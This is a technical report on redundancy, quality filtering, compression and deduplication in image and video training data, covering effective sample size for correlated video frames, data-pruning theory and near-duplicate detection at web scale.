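# Redundancy and data quality in image and video training data

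## What it means for training images and video to be redundant, low-quality or useful

Computer vision systems extract information from images and video and, more recently, produce them. Today's systems are neural networks, which have millions or billions of adjustable numbers (parameters) that developers tune by running examples through the network. Most of the examples come from the web. For *DataComp*, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) assembled a public pool of 12.8 billion images with captions. Pools like this contain the same product photograph from many different shops, and video adds long stretches in which hardly anything changes. Developers therefore want to know how much of a collection is redundant (predictable from the rest of it), how much is of poor quality, and how much is useful. The answers depend on which model is being trained and for what purpose.

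### Training and testing

Training happens in small steps called updates. In each one, the training program draws a batch of a few dozen to tens of thousands of examples, runs it through the network and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the wanted ones. From the loss it computes the gradient, which gives the direction of change in the parameters that would lower the loss fastest, and it moves the parameters a little in that direction. A full pass through the data set is an epoch. Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023), in *SemDeDup*, trained their image-text models for 32 epochs, with about 33,000 image-caption pairs in each batch.

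Developers usually shuffle data before training because the gradient from one batch is a good estimate of the gradient from the whole data set only if the batch is a fair sample. Batches of video in its recorded order are not fair samples. *Learning from Streaming Video with Orthogonal Gradients* (Han, Gokay and colleagues, 2025) compared the gradients of consecutive batches by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity centred on 0 with shuffled clips but could come close to 1 with clips in recorded order, meaning that an update mostly repeated the one before it.

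Hand-made labels are expensive, so developers mostly pretrain a network on a large general collection and then measure it on downstream tasks, the jobs they want it to do. A common protocol freezes the pretrained network and trains only a small extra part for each task. *A Controlled Study of Self-Supervised Image and Video Pretraining under Limited Resources* (2026) uses this protocol for image classification, segmentation (labelling every pixel by what it belongs to), depth estimation and several video tasks. Because the added part is small, a high downstream score has to come mostly from what the network learned in pretraining.

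The loss is a poor substitute for this test. *VidaForge* (2026), an open toolkit for preparing video data, includes 24 pretraining runs on different selections of clips. The selections that gave the lowest loss on held-out clips did not give the best downstream scores.

### Kinds of learner

What a network can learn from an image depends on its loss function. A classifier maps each image to one label from a fixed list, so anything in the image that is irrelevant to the label does not help it learn.

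An image-text model such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned web images, has one network for images and another for text. Each network turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the embeddings of similar content. Training pulls an image's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of the other captions in the batch. The model can classify an image without further training by choosing the class name whose embedding is closest to the image's. Gadre and colleagues score their models this way on 38 classification and retrieval tasks.

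Self-supervised training needs neither labels nor captions. Han and colleagues divide its methods into contrastive learning, self-distillation and reconstruction. Contrastive methods match two altered views of one picture and separate different pictures. In self-distillation, one copy of a network learns to reproduce the output of a slowly changing second copy. The best-known reconstruction method, the masked autoencoder (MAE), receives part of an image and fills in the rest. Image and video generators produce pictures, usually from a text prompt, and are trained to reproduce whatever the training pictures contain. Developers also combine these methods. For example, the network in *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) is trained with masked autoencoding, then hashtag classification, then CLIP-style matching.

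### Three levels of redundancy

Neighbouring pixels in an image tend to have similar colours, and the left half of a face predicts much of the right half. Neighbouring frames of a video also share most of their content. Some models depend on this redundancy within an image or video to learn. A masked autoencoder learns to predict an image's hidden patches from its visible ones, so it would have nothing to learn if the visible patches gave no information about the hidden ones.

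Whole files repeat too. A near-duplicate is a copy of an image or clip that differs only by resizing, cropping, re-encoding or similar edits. Exact copies are easy to find because identical files give identical hashes (short fingerprints computed from a file's contents). Perceptual hashes, which compare how pictures look, can also match copies that have been compressed or resized. But *MONET* (2026), which presents an open collection for training image generators, found them unreliable after flips, crops and colour shifts, and instead used embeddings from a network made for detecting copies. Pairs with a similarity of 0.75 or more were consistently near-duplicates, so it removed them. It kept pairs below that threshold, such as different frames from one series, for diversity.

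Semantic duplicates are different images or clips with almost the same content, such as Abbas and colleagues' example of two golden retrievers photographed in two parks. Neither photograph is an edited copy of the other, but each additional photograph like them adds less than the last. Abbas and colleagues call such a pair "semantically redundant" and use "semantic duplicate" for re-cropped or re-coloured versions of one source image, which this report calls near-duplicates.

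The levels have no sharp boundaries. When Abbas and colleagues sorted web images by their distance from a chosen picture, they found indistinguishable copies nearest to it, then altered copies, then different pictures of the same sort of thing, with no gap between the groups. *Déjà Vu* (2018), a study of how networks memorise images, lists photographs of the same painting and consecutive video frames among the unclear cases. Saving video frames as separate image files in effect moves their redundancy from the finest level to the level of near-duplicates.

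Which data counts as redundant also depends on how capable the model is. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, a study of text models, reports that documents with the same meaning, such as translations, produce increasingly similar gradients as models become more capable, while in smaller models the gradients follow surface resemblance. If the same holds for images, more of a given collection will be redundant for a more capable model. *VidaForge* removes clips more cautiously when only their embeddings match. It keeps one clip from each group of perceptual matches, but up to 20 from a group linked only by embeddings, and it drops each remaining clip in that group only if its similarity to a kept clip reaches 0.95.

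### Low quality

Pipelines for video generators give the most explicit lists of defects. *AlayaWorld* (2026), a model that generates interactive video, uses only clips that pass every check. The checks reject clips that are static, have extreme exposure or have black borders above a ratio of 0.10. The filters in *Motif-Video 2B* (2026) remove nearly still clips and very fast ones, which often contain cuts or a jittering camera. VidaForge also scores clips on attractiveness and the amount of visible text.

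Most of these defects harm some models but not others. An image generator learns to reproduce the watermarks and black bars in its training images, while a classifier can ignore them unless they accompany one label. A blurred photograph of a bus may still be enough to teach a model the word "bus", but it is a poor example for learning to draw one. Gadre and colleagues blurred every face they detected in their image pool, for privacy, and saw little effect on the CLIP models they trained. The same blurring would have harmed a portrait generator more.

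A static clip works well as a still image for a network that learns from single frames, but it is nearly useless for one meant to predict movement. *Kairos* (2026), which describes a model for robots, warns that a data set dominated by static clips of people may fail to teach how bodies and hands move. Captions that do not match their images mislead CLIP and text-driven generators but do not affect a masked autoencoder, which never receives captions. Developers often screen for mismatched captions by CLIP score, the similarity that an existing image-text model assigns to an image and its caption.

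Abbas and colleagues call data "misleading" only if removing it improves the model. They find such data easy to imagine when labels can be wrong, but much harder to identify in self-supervised learning.

Strict quality thresholds alone can leave a clean but narrow dataset, in which polished or static scenes crowd out rare events. *Visko Orbis 1.0* (2026), a live video generator, therefore rebalances its data after filtering.

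### Lossy compression

Nearly all of this material reaches a network through lossy compression, which saves bits by discarding detail that no decoder can recover. JPEG, the most common format for photographs, first separates brightness from colour and usually stores colour at lower resolution, because the eye is less sensitive to it. The encoder then cuts the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and transforms each block's 64 values into 64 coefficients, which range from the block's average level to its finest detail. In the next step, called quantisation, the encoder divides each coefficient by a fixed number and rounds the result. A coefficient of −415 with a divisor of 16 becomes −26, which the decoder multiplies back to get −416. The coefficients for fine detail are small and generally have large divisors, so most of them round to zero, and runs of zeros take almost no space. The JPEG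 quality setting scales the divisors.

Video encoders apply similar steps within a frame and also predict one frame from another. They store how blocks of the picture have moved, plus a residual for the changes that this movement doesn't account for. In the usual arrangement, described in *Rethinking Video Storage for AI Training* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2026), I frames stand alone, P frames depend on earlier frames, and B frames may depend on both earlier and later ones. A decoder must rebuild all the frames a B frame depends on before it can recover that one frame, which is inefficient when training uses scattered frames.

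The same team measured how much storage prediction saves. They stored robot recordings both as separate JPEG images at quality 79 and as video in H.265, a newer standard than the widely used H.264, with nearly equal pixel error. The JPEGs took 121.5 MiB per episode and the video took 12.2 MiB. Only part of that tenfold difference comes from redundancy between frames, because H.265 also compresses single pictures better than JPEG does.

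Most people set video quality with the constant rate factor, or CRF. For standard 8-bit H.264, CRF runs from 0, which is lossless, to 51, with a default of 23. Raising it by 6 roughly halves the file size. FFmpeg's *H.264 Video Encoding Guide* describes 17 or 18 as visually lossless or nearly so. CRF values are not equivalent across encoders. According to FFmpeg's *H.265/HEVC Video Encoding Guide*, CRF 28 in H.265 should look like CRF 23 in H.264 at about half the file size.

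This kind of compression removes only the finest level of redundancy, so two copies of the same video in separate files take up twice as much space as one, however good the encoder is.

### Useful per example, per unit of compute, per byte

Training data is useful to the extent that it raises a downstream score. Write $S(D)$ for the score after pretraining on a data set $D$. The gain from adding material $A$ is then

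$$S(D \cup A) - S(D),$$

which already shows why a duplicate is worth so little: $D$ contains most of what $A$ has to offer. What to divide this gain by depends on what is scarce. Where examples are hard to come by, as with recordings from an expensive robot, the gain per example matters. Where processor time is the limit, it is the gain per unit of compute, and where disks or network links are the limit, the gain per byte stored.

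Gadre and colleagues hold compute fixed by fixing the number of samples the model sees in training. With a budget of 12.8 billion samples, the model goes through a set of 6.4 billion image-text pairs twice and a set of 3.2 billion four times. Adding new examples therefore means repeating the old ones less.

These measures can rank the same data in opposite orders, as the VidaForge runs illustrate. One recipe used a single pass over about 580,000 clips of mixed quality. Another used the same compute for two passes over about 290,000 clips that remained after filtering and deduplication. The table also gives results for two passes over a random half of the mixed clips.

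| Training clips | Passes | Self-supervised model, action recognition (%) | Video generator, benchmark total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 580,000 mixed | 1 | 16.26 | 60.64 |
| 290,000 selected | 2 | 15.71 | 59.74 |
| 290,000 random | 2 | 15.31 | 59.48 |

The broad pool did better per unit of compute for both learners, but the selected set did better per clip, because doubling the number of clips raised accuracy by only about half a percentage point. The gaps are small and the training was short, so the table is better evidence that the two rankings can differ than of how much they differ.

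*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) argues that the best choice of data also depends on training compute, since a network gains less each time it repeats a small, clean set. In *DataComp*, Gadre and colleagues found that the ranking of filters stayed largely the same from their smallest compute budget to their largest. The two results probably do not conflict, because *DataComp* enlarges the pool in step with the budget, so the need to repeat examples stays about the same.

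Storage can change while the other two stay the same. *H-JEPA* (2026), a paper on a model for robot planning, shrank about 5.5 TB of robot data to 127.6 GB by reducing the video to 256 by 256 pixels, encoding it at CRF 18 and dropping files that its program never opened. A network retrained on the smaller copy matched one trained on the raw data, within noise, when both were tested on the original clips. The smaller copy kept every frame, so the gain per example stayed about the same while the gain per byte rose about 45-fold.

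### One hour of video

An hour of 1080p video at 30 frames a second has 108,000 frames of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, which fill about 672 GB at three bytes a pixel. Video is normally stored compressed. Netflix recommends a connection of at least 5 Mbit/s for 1080p, and an hour at that rate comes to 2.25 GB, about 300 times less. Someone who wants still images might instead keep one frame every ten seconds.

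| Form of the hour | Images | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Every frame, uncompressed | 108,000 | 672 GB |
| Every frame, 5 Mbit/s stream | 108,000 | 2.25 GB |
| One frame in 300, uncompressed | 360 | 2.24 GB |

Compressing the hour of video and sampling 360 stills from it happen to shrink it by the same factor, but they discard different information. The compressed stream loses fine detail in every frame but preserves the movement, which the fully detailed stills lack. If the video was filmed while walking through a city, the stills might give an image classifier nearly everything it can use. If it shows an empty car park, a few stills would be enough. A model that tracks objects or generates video can learn almost nothing about motion from frames ten seconds apart.

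The 2.25 GB figure measures what the encoder failed to predict, stored at a quality that satisfies viewers. Rippling water or camera noise can take up a large share of it while teaching a classifier nothing. The figure also stays the same whether or not the training set already holds a hundred similar hours. The frame count measures compute, since one pass over all 108,000 frames takes a single-image network as much compute as 300 passes over the 360 stills. The effective sample size is closer to what a learner could gain from the hour. Statisticians use this term for the number of independent images that would carry the same information as these correlated ones.

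## What theory predicts about correlated and redundant examples

The number of independent frames that an hour of video is equivalent to depends on how far apart in time two frames can be and still resemble each other. If the learner only has to estimate an average, a short calculation gives this number.

### Independent frames in an hour of video

Take a number that a program can measure on every frame, such as the average brightness. Call its values $x_1, \dots, x_n$, let each have variance $\sigma^2$, and let $\rho_k$ be the correlation between values $k$ frames apart, known as the autocorrelation. The variance of the series average is the sum of the covariances of all pairs, divided by $n^2$:

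$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar x) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{s=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\operatorname{Cov}(x_s,x_t) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)\rho_k\right].$$

The 1 in the bracket comes from pairing each frame with itself. The sum comes from the $n-k$ pairs at each distance $k$, counted in both orders. In a recording much longer than the correlations last, $1-k/n$ is close to 1 for every $k$ that matters, so it drops out. An average of $m$ independent values has variance $\sigma^2/m$, and the $m$ that gives the same variance is the effective sample size:

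$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+2\sum_{k\ge 1}\rho_k}.$$

The same factor appears in *Algorithms for Dynamical Fermions*, a physics text on simulations that produce long correlated series.

Suppose the correlation decays exponentially with a time constant of ten seconds, falling to 37% after ten seconds and 14% after twenty. At 30 frames a second, neighbouring frames then have a correlation of $r = e^{-1/300} \approx 0.9967$. The powers of $r$ add up to $r/(1-r)$, so the formula becomes $n_{\text{eff}} = n(1-r)/(1+r)$, the version used in *Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks* (Gahtan and Bronstein, 2025). Here $(1+r)/(1-r)$ is about 600, so the hour's 108,000 frames are equivalent to about 180 independent ones.

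Filming at 60 frames a second doubles $n$ but also doubles the denominator. For a recording of length $T$ and a time constant $\tau$, the frame rate cancels and $n_{\text{eff}} = T/(2\tau)$, here 3,600/20. *Continuous Dimer Angles on the Silicon Surface* (2024), a physics paper, has the formula in this continuous form. Sparser sampling costs little until the gap between frames approaches the time constant:

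| Frames kept from the hour | Number | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 30 per second | 108,000 | 180 |
| 1 per second | 3,600 | 180 |
| 1 every ten seconds | 360 | 166 |
| 1 per minute | 60 | 60 |

For estimating this average, 360 stills taken ten seconds apart are therefore worth 92% as much as the complete video.

Ten seconds is only an illustration, and the effective sample size of an hour of video depends on what is being measured. Camera shake may lose its correlation within a tenth of a second, which gives about 18,000 independent values an hour, while the wallpaper in a room stays the same all hour and gives only one. Correlation may also never fall to zero, because frames from one home, even weeks apart, resemble each other more than they resemble frames from other homes. If the correlation levels off at 0.01, the sum in the denominator grows with the length of the recording,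 and the effective sample size can never exceed 100.

The calculation also applies to training, because a batch gradient is an average over examples. A batch of 256 consecutive frames spans 8.5 seconds. If the gradients of single frames also lose their correlation over ten seconds, the full formula, including the factor $1-k/n$, gives an effective batch size of 1.3. Such batches would produce the nearly identical successive gradients that Han and colleagues measured on video in its recorded order.

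### When correlated inputs carry no penalty

Learning theory has traditionally handled correlated data by blocking, which means cutting the series into blocks long enough for their starting points to be almost independent, then counting blocks instead of examples. Gahtan and Bronstein give the example of a series of about 18,000 examples in which neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.8. Blocking reduces the count to about 230, whereas the formula for averages gives 2,000. When they trained networks on such series, the gap between training and test error shrank much faster with effective sample size than the blocking bound predicts.

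Ziemann, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory*, point out that dividing the sample size by the block length describes a worst case, in which every data point is duplicated many times. They study regression with square loss, where the learner picks the function from a fixed class that has the smallest total squared error on the series. They prove that, with enough data, the mixing time (roughly how long the series takes to become nearly independent of its past) does not increase the leading term of the error.

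A model with one parameter shows why. Let the target be $Y_t = aX_t + W_t$, where $X_t$ is the input and $W_t$ is noise. The least-squares estimate $\hat a$ misses the true value by

$$\hat a - a = \frac{\sum_t X_t W_t}{\sum_t X_t^2}.$$

Suppose the noise $W_t$ averages to zero whatever the current input and everything before it. For any earlier time $s$, $W_t$ then averages to zero given $X_s$, $W_s$ and $X_t$, so $\mathbb{E}[X_sW_sX_tW_t]=0$. The products $X_sW_s$ and $X_tW_t$ are therefore uncorrelated even when neighbouring inputs are almost identical, and the variance of the numerator is $n\,\mathbb{E}[X^2W^2]$, as for independent examples. The formula for effective sample size gives the same answer when applied to $X_tW_t$, the series that determines the error, because all its autocorrelations are zero and so $n_{\text{eff}} = n$.

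The mixing time does matter for the denominator. If the camera has so far shown only a dark room, $\sum_t X_t^2$ is small and the estimate is wild. The sum settles near $n\,\mathbb{E}[X^2]$ only after the recording has covered many time constants. Slow mixing thus lengthens the initial stretch of data that the learner needs, called the burn-in, but does not enlarge the error afterwards. For a linear model with $d$ parameters whose class contains the true relation, Ziemann and colleagues bound the squared error by a constant times

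$$\operatorname{Var}(W)\,\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n},$$

where $\delta$ sets the probability that the bound fails. The $n$ here is the full number of examples.

Whether noise is independent from frame to frame depends on where the targets come from. If a network learns to estimate the distance to a wall from video, and a laser measures each target with a new error, then all thirty readings a second are useful, even if the view doesn't change. But if an annotator mistakes a coyote for a dog and a program copies the label to every frame of the clip, the frames all share one error.

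Many cases lie in between. If input and noise are independent of each other and their correlations decay over times $\tau_X$ and $\tau_W$, the correlation of their product decays at the rate $1/\tau_X + 1/\tau_W$. If both times are ten seconds, the hour is equivalent to 360 independent examples. If $\tau_W$ is one second instead, the hour is equivalent to 1,980.

Ziemann and colleagues do not need perfectly fresh noise. Their bound contains the variance of the summed products, which includes the effect of any correlation in the noise. They still cut the series into blocks, but then apply Bernstein's inequality, which bounds a sum by one term for its variance and another for its largest possible value. The block length multiplies only the second term, which shrinks as $1/n$, while the variance term shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the largest possible value, so it would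 leave the block length in the leading term.

### Learning without mixing

Earlier results had already broken the link between slow mixing and slow learning, for a narrower class of problems. Simchowitz, Mania and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Without Mixing*, analysed a system that evolves as $X_{t+1} = aX_t + \eta_t$, with fresh noise $\eta_t$, and estimated $a$ by least squares from a single run of $T$ steps. For $|a|$ below 1 by a sufficient margin, the error scales as

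$$|\hat a - a| \sim \sqrt{\frac{1-|a|}{T}}.$$

The closer $|a|$ is to 1, the more slowly the system mixes and the smaller the error. The error at $a = 0.99$ is about a seventh of the error at $a = 0.5$. Noise accumulates in a slowly mixing system, so the states grow large relative to each new disturbance and the signal becomes easier to see. At $a = 1$ the system never mixes, but the estimate still converges.

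*Long-Context Linear System Identification* (2024) studies systems whose next state depends on several earlier ones. It defines "learning without mixing" as a rate whose constant is much smaller than the mixing time. *Learning with little mixing* (2022), by Ziemann and Tu, covers general function classes, but only those that contain the true relation.

The result favors video less than it appears to. If brightness follows such a system with a ten-second time constant, an hour of video at 30 frames a second is enough to estimate the coefficient $a = 0.9967$ to within about 0.00025. But the quantity of interest is usually how fast brightness changes, which depends on $1-a = 0.0033$, and the relative error in that is 7.5%. This is $1/\sqrt{180}$, the precision that 180 independent frames would give. The coefficient is easy to estimate because it is close to 1, meaning that each frame has nearly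 the same brightness as the one before. Even a perfect estimate of how one scene changes gives no information about what other scenes look like.

*Estimation of a regression function from dependent data* (Kohler, Krzyżak and Molinero Römer, 2026) gives the closest result so far for deep networks. It analyzes a very large network trained by gradient descent on a series whose dependence fades exponentially. When the true function has smoothness $p$ and $d$ inputs, the expected squared error shrinks as $n^{-2p/(2p+d)}$, up to an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent. That is the best possible rate for independent data. If the inputs lie on a surface of lower dimension $d^*$, then $d^*$ replaces $d$. But the rate leaves out the constant in front, which could include a factor such as the 600 in the hour of video. The paper also extends a line of proofs in which the network's inner weights stay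 close to their random starting values, whereas the purpose of pretraining is to change them.

### Why the guarantees do not cover a network trained online on video

Online training means updating the network on each stretch of video as it arrives. It breaks most of the conditions behind the result of Ziemann and colleagues:

| Condition | Network trained online on video |
|---|---|
| The distribution stays the same throughout | Fails when the camera moves to a new place or activity |
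| Dependence fades with time | May hold within one home, but the guarantee then covers only that home |
| Square loss | Holds for reconstructing pixels, fails for classification and contrastive training |
| The learner finds the exact minimum over the whole series | Fails, since each update uses only recent frames |
| The class of functions is convex or contains the true relation | Networks do not form a convex class, and nobody knows whether they contain the true relation |
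| More independent blocks than parameters | Fails for most networks: at 180 independent frames an hour, 100 million parameters would need over 500,000 hours |

The class must also meet a technical condition that rules out functions with small average errors but huge errors on rare inputs. Bounded, smooth functions meet it, although the burn-in can grow exponentially with the number of input variables unless the functions are very smooth.

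The parameter count matters less than the exact minimum. The theorem does not apply to networks with more parameters than examples, but such networks often learn well anyway. In the one-parameter example, the errors cancel because all $n$ products have equal weight in the estimate. An online learner gives more weight to recent frames, so fewer errors cancel. *Least Squares Regression with Markovian Data* (2020) examines the online case for linear models. One remedy is experience replay, in which the learner stores past examples and draws from them at random. It provably helps for series with a special structure, but not in general.

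A network that predicts the next frame probably comes closest to having fresh noise, because the part of a frame that cannot be predicted from earlier frames is new by definition. This holds only if the network can represent the best prediction and sees enough earlier frames to make it.

### How much new material each draw brings

Effective sample size grows in proportion to the length of a recording. A collection of pictures drawn from a limited stock behaves differently, because the stock runs out. Cui, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples*, model a class of images as a space with room for $N$ distinct items. Each new image takes up one unit and either falls entirely inside the part already covered or entirely outside it. If the first $n-1$ images cover $E_{n-1}$ units on average, the next lands on old ground with probability $E_{n-1}/N$,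 so

$$E_n = 1 + \frac{N-1}{N}\,E_{n-1}.$$

With $\beta = (N-1)/N$ and $E_1 = 1$, repeated substitution gives $E_n = 1 + \beta + \dots + \beta^{n-1}$, or

$$E_n = \frac{1-\beta^n}{1-\beta}.$$

With $N = 1{,}000$ distinct items, 1,000 draws cover about 632 of them and 5,000 draws cover about 993. The 1,000th draw adds 0.37 of a new item on average, and the 5,000th adds 0.007.

Cui and colleagues developed the formula for data sets in which some classes have far more images than others, and weighted each class's loss by $1/E_n$. They note that their quantity differs from effective sample size in statistics, which concerns the variance of correlated samples. They also count copies of an image cropped or flipped during training as the same item as the original, so stronger alteration means a smaller $N$.

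Nobody can observe $N$ directly, and Cui and colleagues use a single value for all the classes in a data set. The formula also assumes that every item is equally likely to turn up, but some items are far more common than others on the web. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 items are popular and receive 90% of the draws. Then 1,000 draws cover about 195 items instead of 632, and 5,000 cover about 484 instead of 993. By then the popular items have repeated dozens of times, while more than half of the rare ones are still missing. Removing duplicates keeps the popular items from using up the compute, but it cannot supply the missing ones.

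### Choosing examples by difficulty

An example can also be redundant without resembling any other, if the learner would already get it right. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) calculates what a learner gains from pruning such examples, or dropping them according to a score of how much each is expected to teach. It uses the teacher-student perceptron, a standard model in the physics of learning. A perceptron multiplies each number in its input by a weight, adds the results and answers yes or no according to the sign of the sum. The teacher is a perceptron with fixed weights that labels random inputs. The student sees $P$ labelled examples and has to find the teacher's $N$ weights, so the important quantity is the ratio $\alpha = P/N$.

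Pruning begins by briefly training a student, called the probe. An example's margin is the probe's weighted sum for that example, with the sign flipped if the label is "no". Examples with large margins are easy, while those with small margins are near the boundary between the two answers. The procedure keeps the fraction $f$ of examples with the smallest margins and trains a new student on them from scratch.

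With random examples, the test error $\varepsilon$ falls only as $1/\alpha$. Each label rules out the sets of weights that would have given the wrong answer. The sets still in play fill a region of width about $\varepsilon$ in $N$ dimensions, so the entropy per weight, which measures the remaining uncertainty, is $\ln\varepsilon$ plus a constant. Let $I(\alpha)$ be the information gained per example:

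$$\frac{d\ln\varepsilon}{d\alpha} = -I(\alpha).$$

As the region shrinks, the remaining candidates agree on almost every random input, so $I$ falls as $1/\alpha$ and the equation gives $\varepsilon \propto 1/\alpha$. The inputs on which the candidates still disagree lie close to the teacher's boundary. If choosing these inputs keeps $I$ at a constant $c$, the solution is $\varepsilon \propto e^{-c\alpha}$, which falls faster than any power law.

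Sorscher and colleagues find that under the best pruning, the information gain per example, $I$, levels off at 1 nat (about 1.44 bits). A yes-or-no label can carry at most 0.69 nats, so part of the gain comes from the choice of examples, which uses information about the teacher already in the probe.

If $f$ stays fixed, the error drops exponentially only at first and then returns to the power law, because the remaining uncertainty becomes narrower than the band of examples that pruning keeps. Sustaining the exponential improvement requires a smaller $f$ for each larger pool, so the pool has to grow faster than the set taken from it. Pruning therefore helps when training compute is scarce and raw examples are plentiful, but it does not help someone who has too few recordings.

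When the pool is small, keeping the hard examples is worse than keeping a random selection, and keeping the easy ones is best. An easy input multiplied by its label points roughly along the teacher's weights, so a few easy examples give the student an approximate direction. A hard input multiplied by its label is almost at right angles to the teacher's weights, so it is useful only for refining a direction the student already has. Sorscher and colleagues saw the same switch in a neural network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

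These results depend on a good probe. If the probe's weights are 10 degrees away from the teacher's, then for large pools, keeping less than 24% of the data gives no further benefit. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46%. When the probe is misaligned, the examples it ranks as hard lie along its own boundary, which may be far from the true one.

The theory also does not account for copies, because it assumes that inputs are drawn independently at random. A pruning method that scores each example separately gives two copies of a difficult photograph the same score and keeps both, so pruning by difficulty does not replace deduplication.

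### The limits of pruning by score

Ayed and Hayou (2023), in *Data pruning and neural scaling laws*, proved limitations of every method that scores examples one by one and keeps the best-scoring fraction $r$. As the pool grows, the kept examples follow the original distribution restricted to the region with good enough scores. Examples outside that region drop out of training, however large the pool is. For binary classification with a sufficiently flexible family of models, the loss on the kept data no longer converges to the true loss.

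Most scores also use the labels. For these scores, there is a threshold for the fraction of data kept, $r$, below which a large enough network trained on the selected examples stays worse than one trained on a random selection, even with unlimited data. For any score, Ayed and Hayou can also construct a data distribution on which it does worse than random selection in this way. They say that in practice the problem appears when about 30% or less of the data is kept.

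Pruning with a score that uses labels can reverse the majority label of ambiguous images. Suppose that of 100 similar pictures, annotators labelled 90 "wolf" and 10 "husky". A good classifier assigns the husky labels a low probability, so a score that favours difficult examples keeps those ten first. If pruning leaves fewer than ten of the pictures labelled "wolf", most of the remaining labels are "husky", and a network trained on them learns the wrong majority. Ayed and Hayou saw such a reversal in a simulation that kept 20% of the examples.

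Their remedy is to fill part of the budget with a random sample of the rejected examples, weighted more heavily in the loss to make up for the rejected examples left out. If training keeps 20% of the data and uses a tenth of that budget for random picks, each random pick counts 41 times. The loss is then correct on average, and the gap closes as the dataset grows. But the method doesn't always beat plain random selection, and with weights that large, a few examples can dominate a batch.

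The two theories are compatible because every input in the teacher-student model has one correct label, so surprising labels never arise and the theorem about scores that use labels does not apply. Real collections contain both clear and ambiguous cases. Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, cover both with an exact formula for the test error of a linear classifier. Their model separates the true rule from the labeller, which may follow a slightly different rule, and from the pruner, which judges difficulty.

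Keeping all the data is best in three of the four simulated situations. Keeping a small set of hard examples is better only when data is abundant and the labels are accurate. If the learner must discard a fixed share of a large pool and the pruner is accurate, it does best to keep the hard examples when the labels are good and the easy ones when the labels are poor. Across 15 simulated settings, the formula was off by 1.8% on average. On ImageNet, the better choice also switched from easy to hard examples, as predicted, when the labeling model's training set grew from 160,000 to 1.2 million images.

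When labels are poor, training on a full data set can even give a worse model than training on part of it. *Asymptotic Theory of Iterated Empirical Risk Minimization, with Applications to Active Learning* (2026) describes a case in which one classifier trains on all of a noisy data set and a second trains only on the examples that the first got right. The second classifier is more accurate, but the method saves no compute because it takes two rounds of training.

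## How much of web-scale collections is duplicated or discarded

Estimates of how many copies web-scale collections contain come from audits of public collections and from developers' reports on their own data. Both kinds of estimate depend on the rule for identifying copies.

### Recognising a copy

A program can find identical files by sorting their hashes and looking for repeats, which is quick even for billions of files. But saving a photograph again at another JPEG quality changes its hash, so this method misses the copy.

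Perceptual hashes can match copies of an image whose files are not identical. The widely used pHash shrinks the image to 32 by 32 grey pixels, applies the same kind of transform as JPEG and keeps 64 coefficients for the coarsest patterns. It stores a 1 for each coefficient above the median and a 0 for the rest. PDQ, a similar hash from Meta, has 256 bits. Two images match if their hashes differ in only a few bits, and a program can find such pairs without comparing every hash with every other. For example, to find hashes that differ in at most two bits, it can cut each hash into three pieces. Two matching hashes must then be identical in at least one piece, which the program can look up like an exact hash.

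Resizing or recompressing an image barely changes its coarse patterns, but mirroring it reverses the sign of every coefficient with an odd horizontal frequency, which is half of them. About half the hash bits then change, as many as between two unrelated photographs.

A neural network can learn to ignore such edits. SSCD (self-supervised copy detection), which several of the pipelines below use, learns to give similar embeddings to altered versions of the same picture and dissimilar embeddings to different pictures. Semantic embeddings, from models such as CLIP, are also similar for different pictures of the same sort of thing.

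*VL-Dedup* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on everyday scenes from the COCO collection and on product photographs. The light edit crops 12% of the image, saves it at JPEG quality 70 and changes the brightness slightly. The strong edit crops 35%, rotates the image by 6 degrees, shifts its colours, adds a watermark and mirrors half the images. F1 is 1 if a method finds every matching pair and no false ones.

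| Method | F1, unedited copies | F1, light edits | F1, strong edits | Pairs found among 2,984 showing one product in different photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pHash | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 64 |
| SSCD | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 141 |
| CLIP image embeddings | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.16 | 33 |

After strong edits, pHash missed 57% of the matching pairs. The result for CLIP embeddings reflects the threshold more than CLIP itself. Liu and colleagues tuned the threshold on unedited copies and set it at a similarity of 0.995, which few edited copies reach. A lower threshold would have matched more edited copies, but also more pairs of different pictures.

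Similarity thresholds vary widely in practice. *Motif-Video 2B* uses 0.9 with SSCD, while MONET uses 0.75. A threshold chosen for one embedding also can't be reused for another. In *VidaForge*, clips of a market from different source videos have similarities of 0.95 to 0.97, although PDQ had not matched them.

### Searching billions of images

The embeddings of two copies of an image are rarely identical, so a program has to measure the distances between embeddings instead of looking up matching codes. Two billion images form about $2 \times 10^{18}$ pairs, and a computer comparing a billion pairs a second would need about 63 years to check them all.

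The usual remedy is k-means clustering, which sorts embeddings into groups around central points called centroids. The program then compares images only within their own cluster. With 50,000 equal clusters, each holds 40,000 images, and the number of pairs falls to

$$50{,}000 \times \frac{40{,}000^2}{2} = 4 \times 10^{13},$$

which the same computer would check in about 11 hours.

Sorting the images takes work too. Finding the nearest of $k$ centroids for each of $n$ images takes $nk$ comparisons, so the total is

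$$nk + \frac{n^2}{2k}.$$

The total number of comparisons is smallest when $k = \sqrt{n/2}$, or about 32,000 clusters for two billion images. The total changes slowly around that point, so 50,000 clusters need $1.4 \times 10^{14}$ comparisons, about a tenth more than the minimum. Real clusters differ in size, which increases the total, because a cluster with ten times as many images has about a hundred times as many pairs.

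For the image generator in *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026), HiDream.ai computed 16,000 centroids from a sample of 2 million images, then searched for nearest neighbours within each cluster of the full collection.

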